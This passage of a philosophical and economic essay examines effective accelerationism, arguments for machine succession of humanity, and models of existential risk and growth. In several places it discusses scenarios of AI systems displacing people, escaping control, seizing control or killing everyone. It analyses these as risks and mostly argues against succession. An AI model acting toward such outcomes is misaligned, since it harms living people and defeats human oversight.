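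But the world of 1800 was so bad because so many children died, and energy matters in that example because it helped to save them. A society can also keep learning while its energy use stays level. Early steam engines converted less than 1% of their fuel's energy into useful work, while the best gas power stations now convert about 60%, so the same fuel can do more than 60 times as much. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796 using almost no energy. If the comfortable society keeps making discoveries like these, it isn't stagnant in any way its members would have reason to regret.

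Efficiency also has physical limits, and a million years is probably long enough to reach them. After that, the main use of more energy might be to support more people or more minds. People who agree about energy use could still disagree about whether the absence of these additional people or minds is a loss. A longtermist may think it is an enormous one, while someone who cares only about people who will exist anyway may see none.

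An accelerationist also cannot condemn the society simply for having stopped growing, because the speed of light would bring every civilization's growth close to zero long before a million years had passed. The accelerationist would have to argue that this society stopped too early, and nobody can judge that without deciding what the extra energy would have been for.

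## Whether human survival matters in itself

E/acc's founders do not say that a civilization's energy is for people. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* compares people who insist on the human form to those who once thought that everything revolved around the Earth. It adds that civilization as we know it would never have emerged if every species among our ancestors had feared being succeeded.

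That may be true, and it is a good reason for humans to be glad that nothing stopped evolution earlier, but it is a much weaker reason to welcome being succeeded. An ancestral ape that foresaw cities and symphonies would have had no use for them, and might reasonably have preferred a future in which its own kind survived.

### What Verdon says about extinction

Verdon doesn't say in either of his two long interviews that he wants humans to disappear, but he doesn't promise that they will survive either. In December 2023 Fridman asked whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. Verdon said that people might "dilute" themselves, since many workers would be AI, but that those who combined with AI would prosper. He thought people would most likely augment themselves with AI, and would coexist with machines that had no tie to biology. Companies already coordinate people and machines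 through trade, and he expected capitalism to keep doing this. He said that people who rejected all this could "move back in the forest".

By 2026, he told Hsu that he hoped for a symbiosis in which neither people nor machines are parasites on the other, though he expected humans who never change to die out. He also wanted alignment to run in both directions, so that humans come to care, as a culture, whether machines persist. He doubted that anyone could preserve humanity as it is, because human genes would keep changing even if people shut down every machine.

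Verdon's answers mix three positions, and each needs a different reply.

The harshest view is that humans matter only as a means to growth. Verdon comes close to this when he tells Fridman that the world will converge on whatever arrangement of matter grows fastest, and that people can join in or be left behind. If growth were all that mattered, a person who no longer contributed to it would have no claim on any resources.

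A milder position is that humans are one valuable kind of mind among several. Verdon calls living matter extremely rare and precious, and he asks people not to "cause unnecessary suffering on the way there". He told Hsu that he would rather die than let a world government use AI to control everyone, partly because it would be "no way to live". That objection concerns how people's lives go, and it would hold even if the world government captured plenty of energy. Studio Dirt similarly describes the movement as wanting to secure the survival of human consciousness and whatever consciousness comes after it.

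Verdon sometimes suggests that humans will survive anyway, which would make the question moot. Fridman raised AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AI systems over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon replied that people are doing the selecting by running the AI systems they find useful, much as their ancestors turned wolves into dogs. He also saw no clear reason why AI alone would beat a combination of humans and AI.

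Dogs have done well because humans chose which ones to breed. As long as people are the customers, companies that sell AI have to please them. But if AI systems came to run the companies that buy from other AI systems, being useful to humans would matter less. Humans might then become more like wolves, which people exterminated in Britain and much of western Europe.

Chess is a discouraging precedent for humans working with AI. For several years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone. The programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Horses are a similar precedent. They worked alongside engines for decades, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960.

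Verdon could reply that humans, unlike horses, own property and make laws. This is probably the best reason to expect them to keep a place in an economy that no longer needs their work. But it assumes that ownership would still protect people who no longer understand or run what they own. The 2023 Palladium essay *Make Yourself Human Again* describes people in such an economy as an "absentee nominal ownership class" and suggests that the arrangement would probably not be stable.

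The essay also reports accelerationists' answers when its writer asked them about extinction. Some said technology had always been good for people, and often didn't seem curious about why. Others, whom the writer calls "honest extinctionists", thought humans had benefited from technology because they had a monopoly on intelligence, which AI would end. These are one writer's impressions and don't show how common each view is. But the second group explains the past better, because a plough or a steam engine still needed a person to decide what to do with it.

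### Others who accept succession

The idea that machines should inherit the world is much older than e/acc. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set it out in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes while we, "their aged parents, silently fade away". He also described how a person might join them. A robot surgeon would scan the brain layer by layer and replace each layer with a simulation, until the patient's mind was running on a computer. If everyone did this and it worked, the human species would go extinct without anyone dying.

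Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk in 2023 called "AI Succession". He argued that people should prepare for succession rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable:

1. No single authority speaks for humanity and decides how the world should be run.
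2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The last step is doubtful as a general rule, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. It becomes more plausible as the gap in intelligence widens, because chimpanzees have no influence over how humans treat them. Sutton allows that the successors could be augmented humans as well as AI, and he thinks people can choose whether to regard them as descendants to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

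Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, is much more selective. He uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future in their place. It would have to be conscious and keep expanding its abilities. Faggella thinks a race between companies or countries would probably produce something unworthy, and he has called for international governance of advanced AI. So someone can want machines to inherit the world and still oppose building them as fast as possible.

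Nick Land doesn't ask whether humanity's successor is worthy. A Palladium essay quotes his 1994 prediction that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". When its writer told Land that the economic system should keep serving human purposes, Land politely called him a "monkey socialist".

The best-known argument on the subject took place at a birthday party for Elon Musk in California's wine country, in 2013 or 2015 depending on the account. Google co-founder Larry Page defended a future in which digital minds compete freely. When Musk worried that they would destroy humanity, Page called him a "speciesist". Max Tegmark, a physicist who heard them argue, described the exchange in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and Musk has told the story many times. Page does not seem to have given his own version in public, so it is unclear how far he would have taken the point.

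### What living people are owed

The word "speciesism" comes from the animal-rights movement. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that suffering matters equally whatever the sufferer's species. By that standard, what a mind is made of would justify neither tormenting a conscious machine nor killing a human. Someone neutral between kinds of mind has to count the deaths of 8.2 billion people as fully as the deaths of 8.2 billion such machines.

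A successionist could reply that the machines would gain more than the humans lost. Suppose an AI painlessly killed everyone and replaced them with ten times as many happier minds. Anyone who judges outcomes only by adding up well-being would have to approve. Most people think this shows what is wrong with that standard. We don't let a hospital kill a patient so that a healthier person can have his house, because the patient has a claim on his own life that other people's benefits do not cancel.

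Living people also have claims against being pushed aside. In the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenant families, often to make room for sheep, which were more profitable. Judged by output alone, the sheep were an improvement. AI systems could displace people similarly, by outbidding them for land and energy, even if no one intended any harm. When Verdon says that people who don't accelerate "get faded out", he could mean anything from losing influence to losing a livelihood.

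Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* accuses the movement of placing a technological imperative, which it presents as inevitable, above human dignity. The charge is fair against the claim that people matter only as a means to growth, but less fair to much of what Verdon proposes, such as a constitutional right to computing power, so that everyone can own a personal AI and no authority can prescribe what people think. He defends this right partly as a way to keep power dispersed, but the proposal also treats individuals as having claims that a government may not override.

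Even so, Verdon does not say where these claims come from. Fridman brought up Jonathan Swift's satirical proposal that the Irish poor should sell their children as food, which balances the books but leaves out "the basic value of human life", and asked whether an AI might reason the same way and dispose of humans. Verdon answered that a single central intelligence would run the world badly because it could not absorb enough information. That is a reason to expect such an AI to fail, but it would be a weak objection if the AI turned out to be efficient.

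The claims of living people are enough to rule out killing everyone, whatever one believes about the far future. But humanity could also end without anyone being wronged, if people gradually had fewer children over a thousand years or all chose to become something other than human. Anyone who would still regret the end of humanity in those cases needs another reason.

### Taking humanity's side

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Nothing bad happens to the readers themselves, yet most would be horrified, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. There would be little point in starting a long search for a cure for cancer or trying to reform an institution. Scheffler concluded that much of what people value depends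 on other people living after them.

It is unclear whether AI successors could fill that role. They could not fill it for a cancer researcher, because machines don't get cancer. A mathematician might be content if machines went on reading her proofs. A man who has spent his life keeping the Welsh language alive would want it to still be spoken at home, and a machine that could speak it perfectly but never did would not satisfy him.

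Verdon relies on something like this himself. He told Hsu that he doesn't need to live forever because he is leaving behind information that will outlast him in culture and technology. This brings him peace, but it can only do so if something in the future takes an interest in what he left. John Greer, one of the interviewers, suggested that people might still want him around. Verdon answered that someone could distil a model of him from his tweets, and that bots already imitate him. He was probably half joking, but a friend who missed him would be unlikely to accept a bot in his place.

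The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued more generally that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it even if we could replace it with something a little better. A family with a difficult old dog does not normally trade it in for a nicer one. Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could outweigh this reason. But on his view, showing that a successor is better than us does not settle whether we should make way for it.

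Bernard Williams went further in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude, after considering everyone's interests fairly, that the universe would be better off without humans. Williams thought the only question left to ask any humans who agreed with them would be "Which side are you on?" He meant that humans do not have to judge their own survival from a standpoint outside humanity, as Verdon asks them to do.

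But people have often used loyalty to a group to excuse terrible treatment of outsiders, and a racist could ask Williams's question too. One answer is to limit what loyalty permits. A father may spend his savings on his own child rather than a stranger's, but he may not kill the stranger's child to get his own a place at school. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to make way for machines without justifying cruelty to them.

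Verdon's remark about genes raises a different problem. If humanity is going to change anyway, defenders of human survival need to say what they want to preserve. The history of languages suggests an answer. Latin turned into Italian so slowly that each generation could still talk to its children. Many languages of Aboriginal Australia disappeared because colonists drove their speakers from their land and punished children for using them. The old languages were lost in both cases, but only the second loss was a tragedy. A defender of human survival can accept a future in which our descendants are very different from us, so long as each generation has a real say in the changes.

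Successionists have a good reply. AI systems learn largely from human writing, so they might carry more of human culture into the distant future than our biological descendants would after a million years of evolution. Whether that would be enough depends on what, if anything, the machines experience.

### A future with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society far more advanced than ours in which nothing is conscious. He called it "a Disneyland without children", full of economic and technological marvels "with nobody there to benefit". The argument that minds matter whatever they are made of gives no reason to welcome such a society as our successor, because it would contain no conscious minds.

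Jezos and bayeslord dismiss this worry because they expect conscious minds to outcompete unconscious ones. They offer no evidence, but the idea has some support. Consciousness seems to have evolved, which suggests that it is useful or accompanies something useful. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain, can often point to a light that they say they can't see. They rarely use this information unless someone prompts them, so losing awareness appears to put them at a disadvantage.

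This shows at most that consciousness helps a human brain. Engineers aren't limited to neurons and small steps, as evolution was. Airliners fly much faster than birds without flapping their wings. Chess programs beat every human alive, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious.

The argument also depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Functionalists hold that a system is conscious if it processes information in the right way. On that view, consciousness could well affect how a system behaves, and natural selection could favour it. According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost none even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. The simulation would do everything the brain did, so natural selection would not favour the brain over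 it.

The arithmetic of competition is simple. Let R be the number of conscious minds for every unconscious one, and s the difference between their yearly growth rates. Then after t years

R(t) = R(0) × e^(st)

If conscious minds grow faster than unconscious ones by only 0.1 percentage points a year, they can go from one in a thousand to parity in about 7,000 years, which is quick by cosmic standards. If consciousness instead uses a little extra energy without giving any advantage, and conscious minds grow 0.1 points slower as a result, they fall from parity to one in a thousand over the same period. If both kinds behave identically, their proportions don't change. Conscious minds also have to exist and be able to compete, which an unconscious AI that had taken over the world might not allow.

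Bostrom's 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution" gives a reason to think s might be negative. It imagines digital minds that increasingly hand over their thinking to specialized modules, because the modules do each job more cheaply. A mind that kept its hobbies and daydreams would lose business to one that did not. Eventually there might be a great deal of useful processing but no one having any experiences. Verdon can't rely on competition to prevent this outcome, because competition would cause it.

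Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators from leading scientific theories of consciousness and checked existing AI systems against it. They concluded that none was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barriers to building one that met the indicators. The list assumes functionalism, so it would be of little use if Tononi is right. Verdon told Hsu that machine consciousness was only now becoming a serious debate. If so, it is too early to be confident that unconscious machines will lose.

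Even conscious successors might lead lives that nobody would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in "Value is Fragile" (2009) that losing a single component of human values could make the future worthless. His best example is a mind that shares all our values except the desire for variety, so it never gets bored. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever across the galaxy. It would be conscious and even happy, but most people would think that something had gone badly wrong.

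Yudkowsky wants the future to inherit human values in detail, including those people use to judge whether a change is an improvement. A simulated human or a well-designed AI could have those values, so his argument is not a defence of human survival in itself, although people are currently the only reliable source of them.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks such fears are mostly fears of change. People in 1700 would have found many of today's values shocking, and our descendants' values would probably shock us even without AI. His argument is a fair warning against assuming that whatever looks strange is bad. But people in 1700 loved their children, got bored and enjoyed music, as people do today, and a machine with a different origin might do none of these things.

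### Five possible futures

The table below compares how three groups would judge five outcomes, assuming each one lasts. The last column covers people who think human survival matters in itself. "Stated" means a prominent member of the group has given that verdict, and "inferred" means the verdict follows from the group's other commitments.

| Future | E/acc's founders | Longtermists | Defenders of human survival |
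|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious AI expands after humans die out | Success (inferred) | Possibly a success, if the AI systems live well (inferred) | Catastrophe (inferred) |
| Unconscious AI expands after humans die out | Failure, despite the energy captured (inferred) | Existential catastrophe (stated) | Catastrophe (inferred) |
| Humans flourish at constant energy use | Failure (inferred) | Good lives, but a great loss if it never ends (inferred) | Success (inferred) |
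| Population settles at one billion | Depends on the energy captured (inferred) | A great loss if it never grows again (inferred) | Acceptable (inferred) |
| Humans and AI expand together | Success (stated) | Success, if their lives are good (inferred) | Success, if humans keep a real say (inferred) |

Most of these verdicts are inferred, so some members of each group would object to them. The founders' verdict on unconscious AI is based on their description of the loss of consciousness as the worst possible outcome. Verdon would prefer humans and AI to expand together, so calling the first outcome, in which AI expands alone, a success does not mean he would choose it. The movement's early programme supported population growth, so its founders might dislike a small population even if it used plenty of energy.

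Longtermists may be more open to succession than their reputation suggests. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Ord's definition of existential risk includes any new moral agents that humans create. On either definition, the end of the human species need not be an existential catastrophe. Most longtermists would still think it monstrous for an AI to kill everyone, but they would have to object because of the harm to the victims rather than the effect on the size of the future.

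All three groups reject expansion by unconscious AI, and all three could welcome humans and AI expanding together. E/acc's founders and the defenders of human survival disagree most sharply about conscious AI that outlives us and about humans who flourish without using more energy. An accelerationist who wants growth has little reason to insist that AI outlive us, because keeping humans alive would take almost none of the available energy. If humans kept all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, machines could still use all but about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A civilization whose energy use was growing by 2% a year would make up the difference in less than a second.

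Someone unsure about machine consciousness also has a reason to keep humans alive. Surviving humans can still choose to make way for their machine successors if they later become confident that the machines are conscious and living well. But if humans die first and the machines feel nothing, nobody will be left to notice the mistake.

The harder conflict may be over who is in charge. Hsu told Verdon that if some ape-like thing that can keep only ten objects in mind is still "running the show" in the far future, something will have gone very badly wrong. Humans could survive without running the show, but they would keep their sunlight only as long as the machines allowed it.

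## Whether growth lowers the risk of extinction

Someone who cares only about human survival could still be an accelerationist if stagnation is dangerous enough. MacAskill fears stagnation largely because of this danger, and in 2021 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

Aschenbrenner has since rebuilt the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes the risk of catastrophe is typically above zero "and may easily be high". By catastrophe they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, so their case for growth doesn't depend on the will of the universe or the Kardashev scale.

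### Adding up the hazard

The argument starts from the hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance of surviving forever is

survival = e^(−X)

If the yearly risk of catastrophe stays at any fixed level above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain. At 0.1% a year, a stagnant civilization would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000.

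Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish two sources of risk. State risk builds up as long as a civilization stays at a dangerous level of technology, such as when countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, such as when a laboratory runs an experiment nobody has tried before.

If all the risk is state risk, each level of technology contributes its annual hazard rate multiplied by the years a civilization spends there. Suppose a civilization spends 100 years at 0.1% a year and then 50 years at 0.3% a year before it reaches safety. Its chance of catastrophe is 22%, or 12% if it moves through both levels twice as fast. Growth might still look like a mistake to people in the faster civilization, since between years 50 and 75 they face three times the hazard of the slower one.

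In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagined a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably go wrong.

A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, objected that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the hazard would fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. This is right about transition risk, but existing nuclear weapons would still pose a risk. People could also make the world safer without growth, for instance by negotiating disarmament, so the hazard rate could fall even if technology stopped advancing.

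The case for speed also depends on technology eventually bringing the annual risk of catastrophe close to zero. If it never does, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, and hurrying can only make it come sooner. A civilization that stayed at a risk of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that rushed to a permanent 0.1% would last 1,000.

Even if growth eventually leads to safety, many people now alive would face the higher hazard along the way and die before the safer period began. Trammell and Aschenbrenner noted in slides for a January 2025 talk that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down. Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion in 2026 by assuming that superintelligence would greatly extend the lives of people now alive.

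### How dangerous it is to stand still

Moving faster may do harm if it raises transition risk. Suppose humanity faces a state risk of 0.1% a year and will be safe in 200 years at its present pace. Its chance of catastrophe over that period is 18%. Reaching safety in 100 years lowers this to 9.5%, so halving the time is worthwhile unless the haste adds more than about 9.5% transition risk. At the same annual state risk, a two-year pause adds only 0.2% to the risk, so it is worthwhile if it lowers transition risk by more than that.

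Trammell and Aschenbrenner took their 0.1% figure for the present from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate policy, where it was an assumption rather than a measurement. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply a much lower state risk from the technology we already have. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which together come to about 0.003% a year. He gave much higher odds to engineered pandemics (one in 30) and AI (one in 10), where much of the danger comes from technology that people are still developing.

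Verdon's asteroid example concerns natural risk, which is smaller still. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated this risk from how long humans have lasted. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, our chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. From the longer record of the genus *Homo*, they concluded that the rate is probably below one in 870,000 a year. That figure covers all natural causes. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century.

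| State risk per year | Catastrophe within 200 years | Catastrophe within 100 years | Cost of a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 63% | 2% |
| 0.1% (Stern's assumption) | 18% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.003% (from Ord's estimates) | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.006% |
| 1 in 870,000 (natural causes only) | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |

The third column also shows how much added transition risk would cancel the benefit of shortening 200 years to 100. If nature were the only danger, hurrying would make sense only if it added less than about a 1 in 9,000 chance of disaster.

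The solar system last crossed the plane of the galaxy, where Verdon expects more asteroids, a few million years ago and won't cross it again for tens of millions of years. Astronomers have found nearly all the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. The danger from asteroids therefore has almost no bearing on whether to build AI this decade or the next.

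### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think growth itself gives people a reason to make the world safer, which would make it easier to believe that a safe level lies ahead. They propose an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which the hazard rate rises while people are poor enough to accept danger in return for growth, and falls once they are rich enough to pay for safety. The name comes from the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality rises and then falls as a country industrializes. Economists later found a similar curve for some kinds of pollution.

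In their model, people consume a share x of what their technology could produce, A, and give up the rest to reduce risk. They might do this by banning a dangerous process or paying for early detection of pandemics. The hazard rate is

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

Better technology makes the world more dangerous unless people spend more on safety. In the paper's illustration, the hazard of extinction is proportional to the level of technology (α = 1) and to the square of the share of output that people consume rather than spend on safety (β = 2). If technology doubles and people keep their consumption the same, that share falls by half, so the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼ and also falls by half.

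Whether they would choose this depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so a rich person gains little from more consumption and has much to lose by dying. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1, and many economists estimate that it is.

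Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran the model with γ at 1.5 and a hazard of 0.1% today. In this run, the hazard starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress in every field raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, and an added transition risk of about 1.1% would cancel the gain. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

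The philosopher David Thorstad thought Aschenbrenner's earlier model was the best argument that humanity is in a temporary period of danger. But he objected that it made risk depend on how much people consume, when technology probably drives the most worrying risks, according to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*. In the newer model the danger comes from technology, and its authors believe this answers his objection. The model still assumes that a rich society can buy safety. That seems true of pandemic detection, but money might not be enough if nobody knew how to make a powerful AI system safe.

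### When faster growth raises the risk

The argument for faster growth applies only when growth speeds up all technologies together. Faster progress on vaccines probably makes the world safer, but the same may not be true of engineering viruses. Much of e/acc's effort goes into speeding up AI in particular, so the movement would need to show that AI makes the world safer on balance.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration is fatal. Safeguards improve with time at their own pace, however fast technology moves, so that after t years

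hazard = A / (1 + t)²

If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk adds up to 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, dangers grow faster than safeguards, cumulative risk becomes infinite, and the chance of survival is zero. Treaties and laws may be safeguards of this kind, because political negotiations do not speed up in proportion to engineering.

Faster progress can also make each step more dangerous. Suppose the yearly transition risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time a step takes, so it multiplies the step's total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, and if ζ is ½, it lowers the risk by about 30%.

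Either result is possible in practice. Testing wastewater for new diseases can cover several laboratories at once, so monitoring them need not cost more when they run experiments at the same time. But every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

When both kinds of risk are present, there can be a best speed. Let v be the speed compared with today's, and suppose that ζ is 2. If the state risk still to come would add up to a at today's speed, and the transition risk to b, then

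total risk = a / v + b × v

which is lowest when v is √(a / b). If a is 0.1 and b is 0.05, humanity should go about 1.4 times as fast as it does now. If b is 0.2, it should go about 0.7 times as fast. The best speed is never zero while there is any state risk, and the December 2025 version of the paper reaches the same conclusion in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes.

2PM, a business newsletter, draws a much stronger lesson from this, telling executives that risk "is outrun". *AI acceleration*, a post on Faster, Please!, uses the 2024 version to suggest that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. But even if the best speed is above zero, it may be slower than today's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because in their model growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They name Andreessen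 as someone who seems to think society should never give up much consumption for safety, and add that their paper gives no reasons for that view.

### How much risk to accept for growth

Charles Jones, whose model of population and ideas predicts an "empty planet", approached the question differently. He assumed that AI would bring both faster growth and a risk of extinction, and asked how much of that risk a society should accept. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year people run it. He describes the risk figure as "completely made up". People should keep running the AI as long as

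value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly risk

Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10. The left side rises as people get richer, because a year of life becomes more valuable to them, and they should switch the AI off when it reaches 10. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5, and they should never switch the AI on.

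Jones then treated the danger as a single gamble that people take when they introduce the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that people should accept, depending on what they gain if the gamble goes well.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
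|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies little risk because, on Jones's numbers, an average American's well-being is already 6 on a scale that cannot go above 7. Unlimited consumption would make life only a sixth better, and ordinary growth would provide much of that improvement anyway.

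The value of a longer life has no such limit. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and for that even people who would risk almost nothing for money would accept a 25% to 30% risk of extinction. The effect is greater for people who put more weight on the future. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving future years more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if the AI does nothing for health, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the AI also halves the death rate.

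The 91% figure depends on comparing AI now with a future in which the death rate never improves. If ordinary medicine, or a safer AI, could bring the same improvement a century later, refusing the gamble would delay longer lives by a century rather than rule them out forever. The reasoning of "Astronomical Waste" would then apply, and a longtermist would wait. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction is worse.

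An accelerationist who cites both papers has to use the same γ for each. With γ at 1, accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction from AI can be reasonable, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model people never spend enough on safety, and catastrophe is eventually certain. With γ at 2, growth can lead to safety, but people should accept no more than about a 5% risk of extinction for faster growth alone.

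### Whether anyone is buying the safety

The Kuznets curve describes what a sensible planner would do, not necessarily what real societies do. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates what safety is worth. American officials value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, depending on how well the spending works. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

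In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk was worthwhile even if he gave no weight to future generations. The average was 8%, according to DT Next. Stanford GSB (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Ord estimated that people spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this estimate leaves out a lot, such as the cost of regulations, but even a hundred times as much would be about 3% of that $310 billion.

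This gap weakens the case for growth as a route to safety, because wealth makes the world safer only if someone spends it on safety. The gap may close as people get richer or more worried. But a company in a race bears all the losses from its own caution and gets only part of the benefit, whereas a single planner would weigh the danger to everyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger from human-level AI depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technical problems. If that is right, growth could make everyone richer and still leave AI companies with the same reasons to hurry.

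### State risk or transition risk

AI could pose either kind of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk, since a machine that would seize control immediately would do so whether it took two years or twenty to build. An AI system in everyday use also poses state risk, because the longer it is in use, the more chances there are for terrorists to misuse it or for it to escape control.

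Accelerationists often see AI as a way out of state risk, since it might cure diseases, detect pandemics and help to prevent wars. Their opponents worry mainly about the transition to advanced AI. If that transition is equally dangerous at any speed, a pause doesn't help unless people use the time to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a scenario in which AI becomes able to automate software engineering and surpasses top human experts 18 months later. In this scenario, half of the danger comes from running each system and half from building the next one, and a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

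That reduction is not evidence that a pause would work, because Li Gan, who built the model, took both percentages from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of safety research to match them. His scenario is more informative about when to pause. Waiting a year with the first, weakest system adds less than two percentage points of risk, but running the most capable system for a month at the end would carry about a 45% risk, even if nobody was building a better one. Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause just before release would therefore be very dangerous in this scenario, unless developers could contain the finished system while they studied it.

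The two sides also disagree about what makes AI safer. If researchers learn how to make AI safe mostly by studying more capable systems, safety improves along with capability, and slowing AI delays both. If safety also depends on theory, careful testing and new laws, which take time however capable AI becomes, then faster development brings dangerous systems before the safeguards are ready. Both views are probably true to some extent, and nobody has measured how much each factor matters.

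Someone who expects AI to end most other dangers can still support a short pause. If those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, getting AI a century sooner might justify several percentage points of added risk from the transition to AI. But if building AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, and two more years of work would lower that to 9.7%, waiting would still be safer, because two more years of the other dangers would add only about 0.2 percentage points.

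## Whether slowing AI would end growth

If advanced AI arrived two years later, the economy would be smaller than it might have been, but it would keep growing. At Jones's growth rates of 2% a year without the AI and 10% with it, the economy in 50 years would be 117 times its present size if it got the AI today and 101 times if it got it two years late. The delay would reduce output by about 14% at any date after the AI arrived. Under a permanent ban, the economy would be only 2.7 times its present size after 50 years, a loss of nearly all the output it could have had by then.

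Even the economy without AI hasn't stagnated in this example, though its growth might not last. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, told the New York Times in June 2025 that the alternative to trying AI was total stagnation. Jones's work on population gives him some support, because if the number of researchers kept shrinking and no machines replaced them, knowledge would eventually approach a ceiling. Anyone who fears stagnation therefore has a good reason to oppose a permanent ban on AI. To oppose a delay for the same reason, they have to show that the delay would become permanent, or that enforcing it would create a power able to make it permanent.

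### Verdon's argument from control to tyranny

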